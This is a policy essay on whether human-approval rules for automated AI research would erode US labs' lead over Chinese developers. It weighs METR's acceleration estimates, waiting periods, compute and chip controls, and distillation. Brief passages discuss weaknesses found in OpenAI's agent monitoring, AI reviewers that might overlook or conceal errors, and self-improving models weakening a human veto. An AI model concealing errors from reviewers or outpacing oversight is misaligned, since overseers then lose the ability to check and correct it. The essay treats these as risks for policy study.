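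The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data over the eleven weeks to the end of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4.

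METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. From that guess, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of that document implied a factor of 1.97.

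METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, which may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Cotra and Denain found a much larger acceleration, roughly sevenfold since early 2026, in the improvement of OpenAI's pretraining loss. Their result, based on 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code, is good evidence that the company's base models began to improve much faster, at least at predicting that kind of text. It does not show that AI did the research. A forum user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March,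 and then applied two years of accumulated human research with plenty of spare compute.

Broader measures of capability show no matching break. In December, researchers at METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output (summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). Earlier accelerations also had causes other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress on three of four measures had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

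How much approval slows research depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. If review takes 5 percent of the cycle, it reduces research speed by about 5 percent when *k* is 2 and 23 percent when *k* is 7. The evidence from inside Anthropic fits the lower figure better. On present evidence, then, the bottleneck argument is mostly a forecast of how much approval will slow research once research is much faster than it is now.

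### A few large runs or every experiment

Requiring human approval for every experiment would slow automated research severely even today. In the safety study by Chen and colleagues, agents trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. If a person had to spend 15 minutes checking each result before an agent could try again, the agent would lose a third of its speed. If that person also worked only eight hours a day, the agent would complete about 11 experiments a day instead of 48, a loss of 78 percent. A developer could hire night shifts and more reviewers to cover more agents, but reviewers can't approve an experiment in advance if its design depends on the result of an earlier one.

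Suppose that a developer trains a major new model every 120 days and needs a week of review before each run. If all research stopped for that week, the developer would lose about 6 percent of its speed. But it would have no reason to stop, because engineers need time to prepare the data and the chips, and reviewers could read the plans and the safety evidence from the previous model in the meantime. If only two days of review remained when everything else was ready, the loss would be under 2 percent, and the chips could do other work during those two days.

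Overlap has limits, because researchers may change the design until shortly before the run, after a reviewer has approved an earlier version. The fixed week also slows development more if the developer trains models more often. If generations were otherwise 30 days apart, stopping everything for a week would reduce the developer's speed by 19 percent.

The number of approvals depends on what counts as a major run. An approval rule that covered only pretraining would cause little delay, partly because it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, such as those Lorica noted between GPT-4o and o3. Extending the rule to large reinforcement learning runs would catch more of these gains, but reviewers would have more decisions to make and less time for each.

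### When chips set the pace

AI researchers, whether people or machines, need compute to test their ideas. If chips are scarce, slow human review may matter less, because a faster researcher would only wait longer for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute a company needs for experiments, for running its AI researchers, and for training the final model, and notes that a shortage of any one could slow progress.

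How much this helps depends on how easily labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labor can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labor can break. A common formula for research speed, with equal weight on compute *C* and labor *L*, is

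(½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*). An elasticity of exactly 1 corresponds to the limiting case √(*C* × *L*).

We use the worst case from the earlier table, in which human review limits labor to 16.8 times today's speed instead of 100 times, and we hold compute at its present level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed without human review | Research speed with it | Penalty |
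|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 6.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 10 | 4.1 | 59% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 1.89 | 5% |

With the same reviewers, the developer loses most of its speed in the top row and almost none in the bottom one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labor were substitutes in their basic model but complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of the leading models. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as those models to be informative, a given stock of chips can run fewer experiments as the models grow. The data also end before AI did much of the research, so they cannot settle which row describes a laboratory full of AI agents.

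Recent experience counts against the bottom row, where research can never go more than twice as fast as today. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of progress without a compute shortage rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though compute could still become a constraint later. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

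Cotra's reasoning is closer to the middle row. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if better algorithms alone doubled the overall pace, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Finding those algorithms takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by roughly the square of the algorithmic speedup. After allowing for uncertainty and for easy discoveries running out, Cotra estimates a labor speedup of about 10 times, close to what Anthropic's staff report.

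The same arithmetic suggests that requiring human approval would slow progress less than it first appears. A rule that slowed researchers' work by a tenth would slow algorithmic progress by about 5 percent and model improvement by about 4 percent. These estimates hold only if the chips stay busy. A rule that left a large cluster idle while someone read a report would waste computing power, which is in short supply.

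The argument that human approval would slow research only a little because compute is scarce also weakens the case for urgent limits. If a shortage of chips kept research to twice its present speed, AI could not outpace human oversight within weeks, and there would be more time to negotiate. The competitiveness objection would also be weaker, because a rival without limits could not get far ahead. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports mixed evidence for such a ceiling and cites estimates that full automation would make progress accelerate in each of three subfields of AI research. Some reasons for approval also have little to do with speed, since a developer can train a dangerous model slowly.

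### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The arithmetic applies to a real commitment by Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

That wording permits a great deal. Staff may test the new model, use it for alignment or security work, or sell it. They may also go on improving capabilities with the previous model. The wait therefore costs Anthropic only the difference between the two models. If the new one makes research *s* times as fast, 14 days of work with the old one are worth 14/*s* days with the new one, and Anthropic loses 14(1 − 1/*s*) days. With *G* days between generations, the share of speed lost is about

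14(1 − 1/*s*) / *G*.

If *s* is 1.5, Anthropic loses a little under five days per generation, or about 4 percent of its speed when generations are 120 days apart and about 16 percent when they are 30 days apart. Under the same assumptions, with generations 120 days apart, the legal minimum that Amodei wants would reduce speed by about 17 percent if the wait were 60 days and 25 percent if it were 90. The formula doesn't apply when the wait is longer than the time between generations. If a developer trained a new model every 30 days and had to wait 60, it would always be doing research with a model at least two generations old.

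Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new AI model, but shorter than all the waits combined because research continues during each wait with an AI model that is only slightly worse.

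If Anthropic waited alone, a rival that moved at the same speed and was less than 37 days behind would get there first. That delay is noticeable for a company whose American competitors are often only a few months behind, but much less significant compared with a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. The exact number of days is very uncertain because the forecast depends on a model of how AI progress will accelerate, but both the forecast and the simpler formula suggest that 14 days is a modest restriction. Häggström and other critics think the restriction is far too modest.

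The slowdown also depends on details that are hard to police. A company that could use a nearly finished version of a model before the delay officially began would lose less time than the formula suggests. Someone also has to decide what counts as capability research, because some changes, such as cleaner training data, can make a model both safer and more capable.

### Six weeks before a training run

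Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November to January better shows what thorough preparation involves. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related work to alignment, security and monitoring, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026). They are preparing clusters with tightly restricted access for sensitive models, cleaning the training data, and replacing some outside software with the company's own. The Straits Times reports that the delay has helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic will extend it if the results are not good enough by January.

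Amodei expects the smaller-scale research that continues in the meantime to recover part of the lost progress. When the run starts, it can use any better methods researchers have found by then. That is largely why Lifland's group put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only a few days. The length of the delay probably understates the setback from transferring staff, because a hundred people who know how to train frontier models are hard to replace.

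Suppose a law required six weeks of such work before every major run, and all other research stopped in the meantime. A developer that would otherwise train a model every 120 days would lose 26 percent of its speed. The real loss would be well below that, because other research would continue and nobody would have to fix the same 18,000 problems again before the next run.

However, Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and did not need outside approval to end it. A regulator with the power to refuse approval might take longer, and might find problems that the company had missed. The case shows that a frontier developer can tolerate a six-week delay at least once, but it does not show how long an independent examination would take.

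### Quick approval and real scrutiny

Approval may be quick because nobody examines the work. The faster the rest of the research gets, the less time a small penalty leaves for review. To keep the penalty at 10 percent when the rest of the work is ten times faster, human review can take no more than about 1.2 percent of today's cycle, or a day and a half if the cycle is 120 days. When the rest is a hundred times faster, the limit is about three hours, for an amount of research that now takes four months. In that time a person could approve the work and perhaps read a summary of it, but could not work out whether the summary was true.

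METR's assessments of Anthropic give some idea of how long real scrutiny takes. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to estimate how much AI was speeding up research, and even then a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it. On 5 November, METR published its view of the research risk from the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. A 90-day waiting period that started on 15 July would have ended before METR published that view.

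But Anthropic kept working during those eleven weeks, so the assessment caused little delay. This supports the view that review can run alongside research. Shorter examinations can be useful too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its live systems.

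When review happens alongside research, a reviewer may reach a conclusion only after a run has started, too late to prevent it. Approval is therefore meaningful only if the reviewer can delay a run when the evidence is incomplete. Developers would then have a reason to prepare their evidence early, and the delays would fall mainly on companies that were not ready.

The reviewer also needs the power to choose what to examine. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. An approver in that position would have had to decide without the information, and the approval would have been only a partial check, however long it took.

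Reviewers can also do some of the work before the critical period. If they follow a project from the beginning, they don't have to learn how it works in the last three hours and can concentrate on what has changed since the previous model. This is the best answer to the dilemma while each model resembles the one before. It works less well if AI systems redesign the training method every few weeks, because the reviewers' understanding then goes out of date about as fast as they acquire it.

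### AI in the reviewer's place

The obvious way to speed up review is to let AI do more of it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on one part of the job by having them choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (Wang, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

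With only 92 pairs, coin flips would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best original result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The small sample also means the rerun does not prove that newer models are worse, but it gives some reason to doubt that this kind of judgment improves automatically as models get better at programming and mathematics. If experts agree with each other only about three times in four, some of a human approver's decisions will also be a matter of taste.

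Choosing the more promising of two proposals is a different task from deciding whether a training run is safe. Much of an approver's work is finding missing tests, contradictory numbers and unsupported claims, and AI may well be better at this than at judging proposals. A person can usually confirm such an error quickly once a model has flagged it, which would save time while leaving the decision to the person. This fails when the model overlooks or conceals an error, because a person who reads only the flagged passages hasn't checked the rest.

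## How far ahead the leaders are, and how rivals catch up

The same penalty can be trivial or decisive, depending on the size of the developer's lead. Published estimates of America's lead over China range from almost nothing to about eight months, and the gaps between the top American companies are smaller than most of those estimates. All these figures are based on models that outsiders can test, but companies keep some of the best models in-house.

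### Weeks between the top companies

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks models by an overall score. In early December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each had 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and ranked twelfth, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*.

How long a lead in points would last depends on how fast scores rise. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of progress. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2, which put OpenAI two to three months ahead. But the margin of error around each score spans about 11 points, so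 even the order is uncertain. First place can also change quickly. Among reasoning models, Google took it from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it on 16 April.

### American and Chinese models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 differ more. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in early December.

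Other sources report hardly any gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which concluded in April that the gap "has effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

A small percentage can hide a lead of many months, and CAISI's method helps explain why. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

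1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tasks together, then compares the Chinese model with earlier American models of similar ability. On its reporting scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solved half the tasks of a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve 93 percent of them. The gap would almost disappear on tasks easy enough for DeepSeek V4 to solve 98 percent, because GPT-5.5 would solve 99.9 percent.

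CAISI's July results show the same pattern. Anyone could use Opus 4.8 at the time, but not Mythos Preview.

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software | 21 | 38 | 57 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 61 | 80 |
| Fixing faults in public code | 75 | 87 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 93 |
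| School mathematics contest | 98 | 96 | 95 |

The models perform almost equally on the last two tests, but GLM-5.2 is far behind on the first two. Those two are more like automated AI research because they require long stretches of programming.

Private tests also tend to show a larger gap, since developers can tune their models to public ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, not eight. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely, although an American agency still chose them. When Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more tasks that are private in October, Kimi dropped from fourth place. 祁, who works in the AI industry, thinks the new tests reveal a gap that the old ones missed.

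The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best model whose weights anyone can download and looked for the most recent record-holding model that was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months by this measure, and six months if the downloadable model had to score higher. The difference in scores averaged 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The best downloadable model in these data was Chinese and outscored Alibaba's closed one, so the figures are a fair guide to China's position.

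AI progress is faster than it used to be. At the speedups METR measured (1.4 to 1.9 times), Raschka's 93 days equal four to six months of progress at the earlier pace, so his estimate is closer to the others than it looks.

The gap also varies by skill. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found downloadable models four to seven months behind on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The difference was bigger on longer attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The best American models also ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

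For released models, a lead of about six months over China seems a reasonable working estimate, give or take a few months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

### Models that only their developers use

In CAISI's table, Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 on the two hardest tests by about as much as Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2. A comparison of only publicly available models would therefore have missed about half of the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 on those tests. Anthropic had had Mythos Preview for at least three months by the time of CAISI's comparison.

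A company's internal models matter most for automated AI research, because its researchers use the best model they have. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so its figures may understate the gap. Anthropic reports that some Chinese companies now keep their best models proprietary, which would make China's true position harder to judge.

A rival can train on a model's outputs only if it can use the model. A developer that used a new model internally but delayed selling it would slow its imitators without slowing its own research. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts the company's own research but not its sales, so a rival could start training on a new model's outputs while Anthropic was still waiting. Legislators who want to protect the lead could restrict outside access to the new model during the wait.

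### The compute gap

China is much further behind in chips than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, because a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appeared to be running. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

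China's Horinger site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites identified, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

National figures show a similar gap to the comparison of two sites, which could mislead if China spread its chips more widely. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s by Cottier and Bye's conversion, well below Colossus 2 alone. Chinese companies also have older Huawei chips, chips from other domestic brands and many from Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think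 it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

American companies also have far more money for chips. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

Chinese models are only about half a year behind, which is surprising given how much less compute Chinese developers have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the capability gap may have stayed steady because the compute ratio has too. It predicts that the gap will grow if leading companies use their extra chips to run more automated AI researchers, even if the compute ratio doesn't change.

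### Chip controls as an offset

The United States can protect its lead by slowing China down as well as by moving fast itself. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule is meant to close a gap in the export controls that let Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

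According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release were still as large a step, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. If it would otherwise work at three times today's pace, it would drop to 1.5 times, and an American developer that human approval had slowed from 3 to 2.7 times would pull further ahead.

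That forecast is a worst case for one company. Moonshot may find other chips, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to exaggerate the harm. But the example shows that a government can recover far more lead with an effective chip rule than it is likely to lose with a light approval rule.

Chan thinks the export controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. The controls made self-sufficiency a national priority, and in 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that China still cannot make the best ones in quantity. It cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The near-term effect matters more if superhuman AI research is a year or two away, and less for a slowdown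 meant to last until 2040, because China may be making its own competitive chips by then.

### Published ideas, hired staff and stolen weights

Followers save effort when they know that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some of them with much less compute.

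Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A company that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps advancing. The leaders can copy too, especially from Chinese companies that publish their methods and models. Researchers also move in both directions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

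Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could give a rival months of work in one day. The rival would still need chips to run the model, and the weights alone would not teach it how to train the next one. But the risk of theft gives a careful developer a competitive reason to slow down to improve security.

Suppose a theft would erase a developer's entire six-month lead. If a six-week pause like Anthropic's delays progress by only three days, the top of Lifland's range, the security work would need to make a theft 1.7 percentage points less likely to save as much lead, on average, as the pause loses. Even if the pause delayed progress by the full six weeks, a reduction of 23 points would be enough.

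### Distillation

Distilling a model requires many of its answers. A White House memorandum describes Chinese entities using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to collect answers undetected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

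Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chan also thinks that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations, though he thinks governments should prevent the campaigns.

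The technical evidence suggests that distillation helps followers a lot, but with clear limits. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones from Alibaba, the largest scored 62 percent on a hard science test and the smallest 34, compared with R1's 72. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of its training. From examples like these, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

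Models copied through distillation may also be weaker than they look. They can do well on familiar benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A company that wants its model to have broad reasoning ability still has to train it by trial and error. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in the hacking tests.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If it is the main cause, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies learn to block it. But the new chip rule took effect at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 would not show which measure was responsible.

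### Whether a slower leader slows its followers

In *["How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question]*, the bloggers tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which depends on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models in research.

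The catch-up formula can include this. Suppose that a share *d* of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader and so moves at the leader's speed *a*, while the rest comes from the rival's own work at speed *v*. The rival's total speed is (1 − *d*)*v* + *da*, and with a lead of *L* months it catches up after

*L* / ((1 − *d*)(*v* − *a*)) months.

A rival that copies half of its progress takes twice as long to catch up as a fully independent one. If the leader also stops all copying and the rival can't replace it, the rival's speed falls from *v* to (1 − *d*)*v*, where *d* is the share of its progress that was copied. The table assumes a six-month lead, a leader that a restriction has slowed from triple to double today's pace, and a rival whose own work moves at triple today's pace.

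| Share of the rival's progress that is copied | Catch-up time if copying continues | Catch-up time if copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 12 months | never |
| 75% | 24 months | never |

The top row is the strongest case for the objection. A rival with its own ideas and chips would not slow down just because the leader did, and neither better security nor export controls would hold it back. In the lower rows, a developer can accept a severe restriction and keep its lead, as long as it guards its models well.

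The middle column is probably too optimistic for the first months of a slowdown. A rival that is six months behind still has six months of the leader's finished work to copy, and it can copy that work at full speed. Its dependence on the leader therefore does more to keep it from overtaking than from narrowing the gap. An objector who fears Chinese dominance should worry mostly about overtaking, but one who thinks a narrow gap makes everyone reckless has reason to worry about both.

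None of this helps a company that is only a few weeks ahead of an American competitor. Export controls don't slow that competitor, and it has less need to copy because it has frontier models of its own. Against a rival moving at triple today's pace, the 10 percent penalty would use up a six-month lead in 20 months and a one-month lead in a little over three.

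## Whether Chinese developers and the Chinese state would hold back

The objection's third premise is that China would not slow down if America did. Whether this is true partly determines how soon China could overtake America. China's leaders might slow their own companies whatever America did, because they feared what the technology could do at home. Or they might keep going until America agreed to a limit, and then observe it. Advocates of joint limits need only the second to be true, so a China that refuses to slow down alone does not prove them wrong. Chinese companies, scientists and officials also want different things, and their public statements do not reliably show what they will do.

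### Companies that want AI to train itself

Several Chinese companies openly want AI to take over more of its own development. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), which made GLM-5.2, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Its co-founder Tang Jie calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Tang also expects it to create new risks for human oversight, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*.

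Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which makes it sound like ordinary engineering. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the field's main trend over the next twelve months. She said developers could already see an "implementable and actionable path" to it. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, notes that her audience was full of policymakers and investors, which gave her an incentive to make a bold forecast.

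MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. Anthropic reported a similar share of its own code in May. MiniMax's models are not ahead of Anthropic's, so the share of code that AI writes must be a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Still, the claim suggests that American companies are no longer the only ones handing most of their programming to AI.

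Research institutes are automating other parts of the work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds that data back into training. The institute said the system had also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve, which varies the design of AI models, their training methods and their data in a continuous loop (New Atlas, *Self-improving AI model has people talking*).

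A developer that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips has an unusually strong reason to let AI improve the software for the chips it does have. Another example is the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's AscendGYM, which tests how well AI can write kernels for Huawei's chips. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, and better ones get more work out of the same chip. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, expects the test to help China "do its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

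This evidence is enough to reject the idea that Chinese developers are already holding back, though it doesn't show that any Chinese company has a system that can build a better frontier model by itself.

### Through robots, and without the name

Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from contact with the physical world. Qian traces this idea through speeches and interviews by company heads and leading academics in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes giving hands and feet to a model that understands language and images. The model then repeatedly predicts what an action will do, acts, and learns from the result. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, favors this approach because existing data contain only what people have already expressed, while the physical world keeps supplying more.

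Qian thinks this theory is popular partly because it fits China's circumstances. China has factories and robots but few advanced chips, so a route to AGI based on factories suits it better than one based on data centers. She has the same suspicion about the American theory that chips decide the outcome, since the United States has plenty of chips.

If Chinese developers really are betting on robots, they are less dangerous competitors than the objection assumes. A robot takes time to pick things up and drop them, and by Amdahl's law that would limit the speed of the whole self-improvement loop, however fast the software became. They would also lose little by accepting a limit on self-improvement through software alone.

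Qian warns against taking comfort from this. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in coding agents, and she argues that MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute are in effect attempting what Americans call recursive self-improvement. Neither used the term, and the institute presented its work as contributing to the state's targets for AI adoption. Qian does not accuse them of hiding anything. Automated programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and a Chinese laboratory gains nothing by using Silicon Valley's terms for it.

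This makes speeches an unreliable guide to whether China is racing, since they could mislead in either direction. It also matters for drafting an agreement, because two governments could sign a ban on "recursive self-improvement" while each sincerely believed that its own companies were doing something else. A limit on who may start a training run of a given size would leave less room for differing interpretations.

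### A roadmap with a human veto

The most explicit Chinese plan appeared in September 2026, when 35 researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper describes five levels, which are summarized in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1, AI carries out improvements that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what a model learns next and how the model adapts once people are using it. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

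The researchers sorted 491 papers by level. About three quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 percent were at Level 5. The levels reflect what the papers attempt, and nobody has yet solved the problem of sustaining gains from one generation of models to the next.

The roadmap presents coding as the clearest route, because tests show at once whether a change to a program worked, while feedback in robotics is slow and expensive. This complicates Qian's account, since at least some prominent Chinese researchers now expect progress to come first in coding, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

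Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. The veto is weaker than it sounds, because a model may already have helped to build its successor by the time a company decides whether to release it. Control over resources is much closer to human approval as defined in this debate, since a person whose permission is needed to use the chips can stop a training run before it starts.

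The Rundown AI contrasts the roadmap, which presents self-improvement as a milestone, with American companies' policies, which treat it as a risk. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at a critical threshold until it has defined suitable safeguards. One sign of reaching that threshold is that improvements from one generation to the next keep taking a fifth as long as equivalent work took in 2024. The written positions do differ, but the American companies are heading for the same milestone, and the roadmap's 35 authors do not speak for their employers, let alone for China.

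### The scientists who drew the red line

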